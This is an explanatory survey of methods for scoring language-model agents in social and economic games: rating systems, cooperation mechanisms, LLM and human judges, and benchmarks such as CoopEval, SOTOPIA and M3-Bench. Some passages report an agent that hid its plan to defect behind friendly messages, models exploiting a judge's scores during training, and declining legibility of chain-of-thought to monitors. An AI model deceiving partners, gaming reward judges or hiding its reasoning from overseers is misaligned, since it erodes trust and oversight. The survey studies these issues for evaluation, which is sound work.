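Fitness still depends on the starting population. With the payoffs in the table, grim trigger spreads only if its share begins above 25%. If it starts at 20%, it earns 1.04 while defectors earn 1.08, so it dies out. Small changes to the rules can also affect which strategies survive. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) ran replicator dynamics on the payoffs of language models prompted with different personas, and letting the players talk changed which personas survived the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

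### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

An Elo rating ignores the size of a payoff and uses only who did better. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

An Elo lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. The classical Elo method updates the ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the result. Testers of language models usually fit all the results at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula and finds the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If model A beats model B in 30 games out of 40, the odds are 3 to 1 and the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. If B also beats C at 3 to 1, the predicted odds of A beating C are 9 to 1. Bradley–Terry ratings therefore cannot represent a cycle in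 which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In the two-strategy example, always defect outscores grim trigger by 1.4 to 0.8 in every match between them. Elo therefore ranks always defect first, while the mean payoff in an even population ranks it second. The 2 points per round that grim trigger earns against itself don't affect its Elo rating, because equal scores count as a tie.

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe that Elo is defined only for symmetric two-player zero-sum games. They also object that Elo is sensitive to duplicates. On a leaderboard where users submit the prompts, someone could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that the model handles well.

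### Deviation ratings

In Marris and colleagues' alternative, each user chooses a model to play with. A go-between draws a combination of models from a lottery and recommends one to each user. The lottery is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no user would gain, on average, by ignoring the advice and always picking the same model. One can then calculate how much a user would gain by always picking a given model, which in equilibrium is zero or less.

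The method searches for the lottery that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. It fixes the ratings of the models that keep that gain from going lower, then repeats the search for the rest. A user who always picks the same model would lose least by picking the top-rated one.

For grim trigger and always defect, the lottery recommends grim trigger to both users a quarter of the time and always defect to both the rest of the time. A user who insists on grim trigger loses 0.2 points in three quarters of cases, and one who insists on always defect loses 0.6 points in a quarter of cases. Both lose 0.15 points on average, so both strategies get a rating of −0.15. They tie because each is the best response to itself, even though two grim triggers earn twice as much as two defectors.

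The method is attractive because extra copies of a strategy leave every rating unchanged. Marris and colleagues demonstrate this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose points if they choose the same move. Average payoff ranks rock first in an evenly spread population and scissors first when most players lean towards paper, while the deviation ratings stay tied in both populations.

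The method's ratings measure how well a choice serves the player who makes it and leave out its effect on others, which is a drawback for studying cooperation. Marris and colleagues prove that their ratings do not change when a player receives a bonus that depends only on what the others do. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the 2 points that a cooperator gives its partner are such a bonus. If the partner received nothing and the cooperator still lost a point, the ratings would still be 0 for defecting and −1 for cooperating.

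### Four ways to make cooperation pay

CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, applies three of these measures (mean payoff, fitness and deviation ratings) to a question about rules. It tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma in every possible match-up, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers then rescaled the payoffs so that a player earns 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates fully.

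In the plain one-shot games, the average score was 0.07. The newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it contributed in about a fifth of cases in the public goods game. As a result, it scored −0.13, worse than universal defection. In some of its written reasoning, GPT-4o correctly identified the action with the higher payoff and then chose at random to stay unpredictable, which supports calling its cooperation an error.

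The experimenters then added one of four mechanisms. None of them forbids defection or creates extra points.

*Repetition* lets the same players meet again, with a continuation probability of 0.8 and a record of the last three rounds.

In *Reputation*, a player meets new partners every round but can see what they did before. In the simpler version, the player sees each partner's own recent games. The fuller version adds the histories of the people those partners played with, which helps the player tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat.

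In *mediation*, a mediator offers to play on a player's behalf according to a published plan. A good plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Under this plan, a player never does worse by delegating than by defecting. If Ben delegates, Ana gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for herself. If Ben plays for himself, Ana earns the same by delegating as by defecting, because the mediator defects for her.

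*Contracts* transfer points between players according to their actions. Suppose the players agree that anyone who cooperates receives 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each player gets 2 points. If only Ana cooperates, she gets 0 + 2 = 2 and Ben gets 3 − 2 = 1. Whatever Ben does, Ana now earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

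The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and the most popular proposal went into the game.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
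| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The reputation rows have no second figure because replicator dynamics needs a fixed payoff for one model against another, and there is none when partners change every round.

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism allows players to reach that outcome in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough continuation probability, and for the simpler kind of reputation, the result holds only under a weaker notion of equilibrium. But always defecting also remains an equilibrium. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models understood the mechanisms and coordinated on using them.

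Contracts probably did best because they left the agents the least to work out. Once a good contract was in force, cooperating was often the better choice whatever the others did. Because the agents voted on contracts, one good proposal could be enough for the whole group. With mediators, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their move over to the mediator, even when its plan was sound.

The average for repetition varies widely between games. On the same scale, it is about 0.89 in the trust game, 0.77 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. In the public goods game, a single free-rider in a group of three can cause cooperation to collapse, and several models defected in the first round.

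The models used reputation to punish defection but not to reward cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Oddly, they also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history, which gave partners no reason to build a good record. Showing the models the longer histories made matters slightly worse.

### Why selection raised cooperation

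Without a mechanism, selection removes the models that others exploit. As GPT-4o's share shrinks, the defectors lose the partner that was giving them points, and the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

With a mechanism in place, the models that earn least are the ones that fail to use it. A model that won't delegate to a sound mediator, or that defects early in a repeated game, loses the gains that the others share. As these models become rarer, the rest meet reliable partners more often and earn more, as grim trigger does in the worked example. Average earnings rise most where one bad partner does the most damage. In the repeated public goods game, the average rises from 1.17 points to 1.50, the payoff from full contribution.

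This supports the claim that cooperation can persist among agents that act only to increase their own points. It is weaker evidence about an open market, because the simulation began with equal shares of six models, most of which could already cooperate when doing so earned them more points, and let no new ones enter. Tewolde and colleagues did not test agents trained or scaffolded for these games, including agents built to exploit the others, and leave this to future work. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so a population that starts with too few cooperators could end up all defecting.

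### Ten models in 22 games

CoopEval holds the agents fixed and varies the rules of a few dilemmas. He et al. cover a wider range of situations, using five families of games: simple matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, economic games, bluffing games, hidden-role games and games of alliances. Ten models played 4,588 episodes. In hidden-role games, one model filled every seat on a team, and every model played both sides. The models ranged from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, so the rankings are not direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

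GPT-5-mini came first overall with a rating of 1122, ahead of GPT-4o at 1066. Qwen3-1.7B came last at 922. No model led in every game, and Qwen3-1.7B came first in three.

In the Minority Game, players earn points by picking the less popular of two options. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, so no strategy can beat a random player by much, and coming first is weak evidence of skill.

In Insider, a group asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, while one player who already knows it tries to steer them without being noticed. The group then votes on who the insider was. Qwen3-1.7B's questioners played so poorly that the insider usually had to say the word, which gave the insider away. They caught the insider in 76% of the games where someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's questioners caught the insider in 26% of such games, because they found the word together and so learned nothing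 about who had known it.

In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants try to get goods past an inspector and may offer bribes. Merchants who offered a bribe were carrying contraband 85% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B hardly ever smuggled, and as the inspector it searched 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. GPT-5-mini searched only 20% of them, took the money, and let the smugglers gain more than it did. Qwen3-1.7B's first place seems deserved, although a habit of searching almost every bag could produce the same result as insight into bribery.

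Qwen3-1.7B won the Insider games, but for a reason close to the opposite of social intelligence. He et al. found this only by going back to the transcripts, which counts against scoring agents by outcomes alone.

A model's score in the same game also varied with its role. In Resistance, where secret spies try to sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini was rated 1296 when hunting spies and 1076 as a spy, while Qwen2.5-3B was rated 603 when hunting spies and 1050 as a spy. A single rating for each game would hide the difference between how well a model detects deception and how well it deceives.

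### Comparison with other tests

He and colleagues compared the ratings with standard tests using rank correlations, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Overall ratings correlated at 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.89 and 0.83 with two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. Ratings in the economic games had almost no correlation with general knowledge (−0.05 and 0.05 on two tests), and their correlations with theory of mind were −0.09 and 0.41.

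These results do not establish that hidden-role games measure social understanding or that economic games measure something the standard tests miss. The comparison covers only ten models of very different sizes, so the hidden-role result may mean only that larger models do better at most things. The economic ratings are based on two games and are fairly noisy. Comparing rankings from two random halves of the data gives an estimated reliability of 0.68 for the economic games and 0.94 for the hidden-role games. The overall ranking also gives more weight to the hidden-role games, which supplied 43% of the episodes, but weighting the five families equally barely changes it.

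The tournament also tested language models as judges. A judge read every transcript and scored the players on the rubric of the SOTOPIA benchmark. In 92.5% of comparisons between two players with different results, the judge gave the higher score to the player who had done better. However, the transcripts included the results, and one of the rubric's seven parts measures whether the player achieved its goal. Without that part, agreement fell to 81.0%, and the judge could still see who had won. The test therefore shows that judges can recognize results stated in a transcript, but not how well they would judge a conversation without stated results.

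### When winning is the wrong goal

Scoring by points and scoring by wins both follow the game's rules, but they can reward opposite behaviour. In SocialGym's bargaining game, two players divide 10 tokens in each round, and both get nothing if the responder refuses the offer. A responder who accepts an offer of 4 tokens gains 4 but falls 2 behind the proposer, while one who refuses gains nothing and stays level. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. Elo ratings are based on wins, so they reward GPT-4o for refusing offers that would have given both players tokens.

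Refusing a deal that gives the other side more makes sense for someone playing to win, but rarely for someone selling a car, because a seller who makes $400 is no worse off if the buyer saves $600. Scoring a mixed-motive game by wins instead of payoffs removes the players' common interest and leaves only the conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects can never finish behind its partner, while tit for tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments on total points, can never finish ahead of its partner because it defects only after the other player has.

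He and colleagues left four cooperation and coordination games out of the Elo ratings and instead reported the share of comparisons each model won. This does not solve the problem, because a tie still counts as a comparison but not as a win, so four players who each put everything into the public pot would all score 0%.

Total points avoid this fault, but they can also reward exploitation. When Tewolde and colleagues' models played the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the highest mean payoff, 1.78 points, which is more than the 1.50 each player gets from full cooperation. Contract payments only move points between players, so its extra points came from the others. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had kept their money. These averages come from three runs that differed a lot, but the pattern fits the experimenters' remark that Claude was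 sometimes too nice under contracts. In one simulation of selection, Qwen3-30B began second-best but ended second-worst as the partners its high score depended on became rarer.

### Rankings in a different population

Researchers can partly test how much a ranking depends on the co-players. He and colleagues recalculated each model's rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents, and it moved by only 8 points on average, which is reassuring at first sight. A score from their tournament is therefore a good guide to how a model would do against other members of the same group.

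A tournament rating predicts an agent's results against opponents outside the tournament much less well than its results against those in it. As werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of games against the other nine models but only 37% against villagers played by GPT-5-mini. None of its tournament opponents was as good at finding werewolves as GPT-5-mini itself, so its rating as a werewolf partly measures how weak the villagers were. The 89% figure would badly mislead a developer whose agent will meet equally capable agents.

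New generations of models also change the population, and a company's rank in one study is a poor guide to its rank in another. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes ranked OpenAI's GPT-4o behind models from Anthropic and Google. That study used a different game, in which players decide how much to give to others, and this difference may partly explain the reversal.

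Testers can publish each model's payoff against every other model, as Tewolde and colleagues do. A reader who expects to deal mostly with one kind of agent can then give those match-ups more weight and calculate a ranking for that population.

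## Scoring conversation and reasoning with judges

Two agents can earn the same points for different reasons. Suppose each has cooperated for nine rounds of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. One intends to cooperate in the last round too, while the other plans to defect because nobody can punish it afterward. Their scores so far are identical, so someone choosing between them on points would have no reason to prefer the first.

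Many social skills never affect a payoff. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, who meet for coffee. Alex's new company has just raised money. Jamie's department is losing staff, and he mentions answering emails at 2 a.m. A good reply from Alex would show concern without sounding smug, but it would not earn either of them anything.

An agent can also fail in ways that its goal does not capture. In a role-play from the *SOTOPIA* benchmark (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a model plays a prisoner who has to persuade another prisoner to confess. The model begins by revealing its character's secret, that she covered up her brother's crime. A score for persuasion would not penalize this disclosure.

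People who let an agent act for them want a good deal, but they also want the agent to keep confidences, leave their relationships intact and not turn on a partner when it gets the chance. In the third approach, a judge therefore reads what the agents wrote and rates their conduct. The judge can be a person or a language model (an LLM judge), which is far cheaper.

### How SOTOPIA works

Zhou and colleagues drafted 90 scenarios and 40 characters with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. The characters have jobs, personalities, values and secrets. Five different pairs of characters play each scenario, which makes 450 tasks.

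Each character has a goal that the other cannot see. Friends, relatives and romantic partners know everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers know nothing. The characters take turns, and on each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave. An episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. The judge then scores each character on seven dimensions.

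In one scenario, a seller offers a new Samsung phone for $650. His private target is $610 and the buyer's is $454, so no price meets both targets. Each player gets a bonus for beating their target and a penalty for missing it by a lot. In one episode, a person playing the buyer objected that a private sale comes without a warranty. The seller offered $620 and remarked that this was slightly above his target. The buyer countered with $400, arguing that the phone might not really be new.

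The table continues the episode with an invented ending, in which they settle on $530, and invented scores.

| Dimension | Range | Evidence in the phone sale | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | The price misses the buyer's target by $76 and the seller's by $80 | 5 | 5 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Both talk like people haggling over a phone | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | The buyer learns about the phone and the seller's limits | 3 | 1 |
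| Secrets | −10 to 0 | The seller gives away his approximate target | 0 | −2 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Two strangers part on civil terms | 0 | 0 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Neither breaks a law or a serious norm | 0 | 0 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | The buyer saves $120, and the seller sells a phone he doesn't need | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **2.6** | **2.0** |

A payoff score would show that the two bargainers did about equally well. The rubric also captures the seller's mistake, which could have cost him money against a sharper buyer.

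The average is harder to defend. Half of the buyer's total comes from sounding like a real person, and in the experiments believability made up about 40% of GPT-4's total. If the buyer had bullied the seller into a lower price, gaining three points for the goal and losing three for the relationship, the average would have stayed the same. Few people would regard those outcomes as equivalent, and their preference would depend on whether they expected to meet the seller again. Zhou and colleagues publish all seven scores, so readers can ignore the average, but later studies often use it to rank models.

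### How closely GPT-4 matched human raters

Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments by having two people rate each of 222 episodes. Only 43 of 235 applicants passed the test to qualify as raters. GPT-4 received the same instructions as the raters.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between human raters with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. They sorted the ratings into five equal bands, so two people rating at random would choose the same band 20% of the time. The overall kappa was 0.503, which they call moderate agreement. It means that two raters chose the same band about 60% of the time. This kappa averages seven very different values, shown here beside GPT-4's correlation with the human ratings of characters played by models.

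| Dimension | Agreement between people (kappa) | GPT-4's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Financial benefit | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Secrets | 0.95 | 0.22 |

GPT-4 was best at judging goals and money, which a payoff score could also measure. It was worst at judging secrets and social rules, which are among the main reasons for using a judge. It often scored these higher than any of the human raters did.

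The rarity of leaks makes the near-perfect human agreement on secrets less impressive. Most of the correct scores were probably 0, and two raters who always answered 0 would have agreed perfectly. A correlation, however, depends on the episodes whose scores differ from the rest, and GPT-4 often misjudged those.

For relationships, the difficulty is that the human raters disagree. Their kappa of 0.16 means that two raters chose the same band only a third of the time. No judge can closely match human opinion when people disagree this much, and averaging more raters would give a more stable score without showing who was right.

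The SOTOPIA results show little sign that GPT-4 favoured its own writing. As judge, GPT-4 gave its own characters an average of 7.6 for goal completion, where human raters gave 7.3. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5 (6.5 against 5.2) and Llama 2 (5.4 against 4.3). The human averages come from a smaller sample, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-4 inflates weaker models' scores more than its own. GPT-4 and the human raters ranked the three models in the same order.

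Newer judges may be better, but a high agreement figure can be misleading. For example, the judge used by He and colleagues could see the game results in the transcripts.

### People and GPT-4 on the hardest tasks

Zhou and colleagues also picked out 20 tasks that were especially hard for GPT-4 and called this set SOTOPIA-hard. People played 40 episodes with GPT-4 and 20 with each other, without knowing whether their partner was a person or GPT-4.

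| Average goal completion | Scored by GPT-4 | Scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, playing with a person | 4.85 | 5.25 |
| People, playing with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 |
| People, playing with people | 6.15 | 6.05 |

People achieved more of their goals than the GPT-4 players they faced, and the difference was statistically significant in the scores from both kinds of judge. None of the other six dimensions showed a significant gap. People also used fewer words, averaging 17 per turn compared with GPT-4's 46.

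The transcripts suggest some reasons. When GPT-4 played the phone buyer, it sometimes opened with its target price of $454, so any concession meant paying more than its target. It also tended to propose a compromise early, for instance when two characters wanted different music, while people held out for what they wanted.

The comparison favours people, however, because the researchers chose tasks on which GPT-4 had done poorly. If they had chosen twenty tasks on which people had struggled, the ranking might have been reversed. The result is also for a model from June 2023, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

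### What happens when models train on a judge's scores

Later researchers used SOTOPIA to train models as well as to test them. This makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because a model rewarded for high scores will learn whatever raises them, including how to exploit those mistakes. In *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), GPT-4 rated the conversations used for training and also evaluated the trained models. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings grew for those models, which suggests that GPT-4 may have overstated their improvement.

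In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when a judge rated its reply as progress toward the model's goal. In early versions the replies grew longer but the strategy didn't improve, so they added a penalty for length. Their final method scored up to 15.6% higher than GPT-4o, which was both a contestant and the judge. Two other judges gave different scores but ranked the same method first. This makes the ranking more believable than the size of the lead, although all three judges could share a bias.

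### Human votes in Social Arena

Social Arena replaces the LLM judge with human annotators, who cast 17,676 votes across 5,702 scenarios. Recruiting and training them cost $132,400. SOTOPIA had 90 scenarios, many drawn from a few existing datasets. Social Arena creates its scenarios by combining six features, including how many people are involved, whether their interests conflict, and how formal the occasion is.

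Two anonymous models each write the next reply for the same character, along with the character's thoughts about what the others feel, want, know and believe. At least three annotators judge whether the first reply is better, the second is better, both are good or both are poor, and they must explain their choice. The majority decides each comparison, and the results are converted into Elo ratings.

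GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the highest ratings of the 15 models, with little difference between them. The order of the models changed with the situation. For example, a ranking based on half of the friendship scenes predicted the ranking on the other half well, but predicted the rankings for romance and family life poorly. A single overall rating would be of limited use to someone choosing a model for one of these settings.

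Six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' criticisms concerned what the character did, such as failing to calm a conflict or to see a matter through. Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations better than they act in them. The comments only partly support this, since people may notice a clumsy reply more easily than a mistaken belief about someone's feelings.

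The researchers then asked four language models to judge 152 of these comparisons, using labels from three human experts as the reference. The models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max) matched the reference label 43–45% of the time, compared with 84% for individual annotators. Guessing among the four labels would match it about 25% of the time.

This looks much worse than GPT-4's correlation of 0.71 on goal completion in SOTOPIA, but the tasks differ. SOTOPIA's judge had to tell successful conversations from failed ones, and some of the models were very weak. Social Arena's judges had to choose between two replies to the same remark, often from models of similar quality. They also had to decide when both replies were good or both poor, and judges who agree on which reply is better can still disagree about that. The annotators had an advantage because they were trained on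 the same guidelines as the experts. Even so, a gap of about 40 points is too large to dismiss, and it is a strong reason not to let an LLM judge decide between two competent agents on tact alone.

Human judging is expensive and also limited in scope. To keep the work manageable, each contest covers only one reply, so annotators cannot see whether a character later keeps a promise or whether a soothing remark repaired a friendship. A single reply is also little help in detecting an agent that is waiting to exploit its partner.

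### Separate scores for actions, reasons and messages

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, take on that problem by returning to games with fixed payoffs and adding judges. The benchmark has 24 games in four levels:

- Level 1 has one-shot games for two players, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt.
- Level 2 has longer relationships. In one game, for instance, players insure each other against losses that only the victim can see, so either can file a false claim.
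- Level 3 has groups that share a resource, fund a public good or vote on their own rules.
- Level 4 has hidden information, including Werewolf, an auction in which bidders can collude, and a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker.

Eleven models played, and 50 people recruited online completed all 24 games. Each player gets three scores from 0 to 100. The action score comes from a formula, which may include the cooperation rate, the payoff and how often the player exploited a cooperative partner. For the reasoning score, Claude Opus 4.5 rates the short explanation that accompanies each move on qualities such as planning ahead and thinking about the opponent. For the message score, the same model labels each message as a promise, a threat, an accusation or one of 12 other types, and rates its clarity, credibility, persuasiveness and consistency with the player's actions.

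The table gives the level 4 averages for people and five of the models.

| | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

GPT-5 pro, Gemini 3 Deep Think and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale are set up to reason at length before they answer. They have the best reasoning scores and the worst message scores of the five, a pattern that Xie and colleagues call "overthink-undercommunicate". For GPT-5 pro the gap is 25 points at level 4 and 17 at level 1, where there is less need to persuade. Its action score is close to those of the other strong models, so scoring actions alone would not have revealed the weakness.

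Comparing versions of one model gives better evidence that extended reasoning is linked to lower message scores. Gemini 3 Deep Think is Gemini 3 Pro with more thinking enabled. Its reasoning score on level 4 is 6.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, and its message score is 13.2 points lower. The cause is still unclear. A model that thinks for longer might write curt messages, or it might avoid promises because it has worked out that breaking them could later be to its advantage. The second would indicate caution or bad faith rather than a lack of skill.

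### Problems with the M3-Bench scores

Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one of the models being judged, and it gave its own messages the highest score at every level. This does not prove favouritism, because it also gave several competitors much higher reasoning scores than its own. The main findings held when Xie and colleagues used a different judge on some of the episodes, and they found no significant bias towards any company's models. They also report that the judge agreed strongly with three experts on 200 episodes. These checks make the large gap between reasoning and message scores credible, but they are not enough to make a three-point lead meaningful.

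A more basic problem is that the action formula can give a poor score to an agent that follows its instructions perfectly. The prompt tells every player to maximise its own total payoff, which means defecting in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but the formula deducts points for defecting. GPT-5.1's score of 97 in this game requires a cooperation rate of at least 94%, whereas Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models with the same goal defected almost every time. M3-Bench names the game in its prompt and lets players talk in half of its episodes, which may account for some of the difference.

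One published score also contradicts the scoring formula. Two of the four equally weighted parts of the Prisoner's Dilemma score measure cooperation, so a script that always defects cannot get more than 50, but Xie and colleagues report 61. This unexplained discrepancy is a reason not to put much weight on the exact values.

### Were people more consistent?

Xie and colleagues' other main finding is that people were more consistent across the three scores than models were, even when the best models earned more. They measure this with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a player's three scores, after dividing each by 100. If the scores are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ and their mean is $\mu$, then

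$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(s_1-\mu)^2 + (s_2-\mu)^2 + (s_3-\mu)^2\right]}.$$

In Kuhn poker, people scored 72 for actions, 70 for reasoning and 68 for messages, which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.016, lower than any model's. GPT-5 pro scored 88, 92 and 60, for a $\sigma$ of about 0.14.

The finding does not hold in every game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, $\sigma$ was 0.012 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.029 for people. Applying the formula to all six level 4 games gives an average of about 0.034 for people, 0.026 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.107 for GPT-5 pro. People were far more consistent than the models that reason at length, but not more consistent than the most consistent of the other models.

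$\sigma$ also probably doesn't measure what most people mean by consistency. It compares the quality of a player's actions, reasons and messages, but not their content. A player who scores 40 on all three counts as perfectly consistent, and so does a liar whose moves, planning and lies are all excellent. People's $\sigma$ in Kuhn poker was low partly because they were mediocre at all three.

It is also unclear what the judge was scoring as the human participants' reasoning, because Xie and colleagues' list of the data collected from them includes moves, payoffs, response times and chat messages, but no written explanations.

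### Written reasons as evidence of motive

One M3-Bench episode closely resembles the example of the agent that waits for the last round. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both knew the tenth was the last. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The judge's scores for Kimi, on a scale of 0 to 100, changed well before it defected.

| Rounds | Action score | Concern for mutual benefit in its explanations | Self-interest in its explanations |
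|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 |

Kimi's messages stayed friendly throughout, though it avoided any clear promise about the last round. Its explanations contained some warning that it would defect, but someone who read only its moves and messages would have expected it to keep cooperating. This is the best illustration of what judges can add to payoffs, but it is a single episode that the researchers selected, and standard theory predicts a defection in the last round anyway. To show that explanations are useful as a warning, a study would have to count how often they become more self-interested without a defection following, and how often a defection comes without warning.

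The explanations may not reveal why a model acted. M3-Bench limits each one to 120 tokens, roughly 90 words, and tells the model to explain why its move maximises its payoff. The required format puts the explanation after the message and the move. If a model does no other reasoning, it chooses its move before explaining it, so the explanation cannot have influenced that move. A model that reasons at length first may leave its actual reasons out of the explanation, and the judge never reads the earlier reasoning. The high reasoning scores of GPT-5 pro and similar models therefore reflect how well they justify their moves in a short explanation.

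Xie and colleagues accept that the explanations may not reflect what happened inside the model, but argue that a mismatch between words and actions is worth flagging whatever its cause, since a model that defects after stating that it will cooperate is a risk whether the statement was a lie or the plan changed later. This is a good reason to compare an agent's words with its actions, but the comparison can't warn anyone of a defection beforehand, because the mismatch appears only when the agent defects.

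Explanations are still useful for this, but more so when they are incriminating. An owner has good reason to worry if an agent writes that it plans to cheat in the last round, but an agent that writes only about trust and mutual benefit may be sincere or may have left its plan out. Innocent explanations will probably become less reassuring as models improve. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which they learn from large amounts of text.

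## Using human behaviour as the standard

Some researchers think tests of social skill should start by comparing a model's moves with the moves people made in the same game. The model's moves are on record, but its written explanation may leave out its real reasons.

Economists and psychologists have run these games with people for decades. They know roughly how many people cooperate, how people react to betrayal, and how behaviour changes with the payoffs and the partner. Not all of this can be predicted from theory alone. In a game with several equilibria, for example, an agent needs to know which one its partner expects. If an agent will mostly play with people, human behaviour is the relevant standard.

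Human experiments also offer a method for finding causes. When a participant does something odd, the experimenter changes one feature of the game and runs it again. This works even better with a model, which can start each run with no memory of the previous one.

### GPT-4 holds a grudge

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used this method on five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. The models first played each other in 1,224 two-player games, each lasting ten rounds, with two possible moves per player in each round. GPT-4 earned the most overall. It did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma family but less well in games where the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes.

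In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 10 and the other earns 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against this partner, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the other nine. The table compares this with two more forgiving strategies.

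| GPT-4's response to the first defection | GPT-4 | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in every later round (what it did) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Cooperate throughout | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4 earned the most points for itself by continuing to defect after its partner had defected, but this gave the pair the lowest combined score. Both players knew when the game would end, so standard theory also recommends defecting. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "unforgiving and selfish", but only "unforgiving" fits all of its play. When paired with a script that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, although it would have earned 100 by always defecting. It exploited a cooperative partner from the start only when the experimenters told it in advance what the partner would do.

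People are more forgiving when they know that other players sometimes make mistakes. When the experimenters gave GPT-4 the same information, it also started cooperating again.

### What taking turns earns

Battle of the Sexes is a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Here Ana prefers football and Ben prefers ballet.

| | Ben: football | Ben: ballet |
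|---|---|---|
| **Ana: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Going to football together and going to the ballet together are both Nash equilibria. If they choose football ten times, Ana gets 100 points and Ben gets 70. If they take turns, each gets 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85. The total is 170 either way, but taking turns gives neither of them much reason to hold out for a better deal. If both hold out, they get nothing. If each tosses a coin every evening, they meet half the time and average 42.5 points each. Taking turns is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, since anyone who breaks the pattern spends that evening alone.

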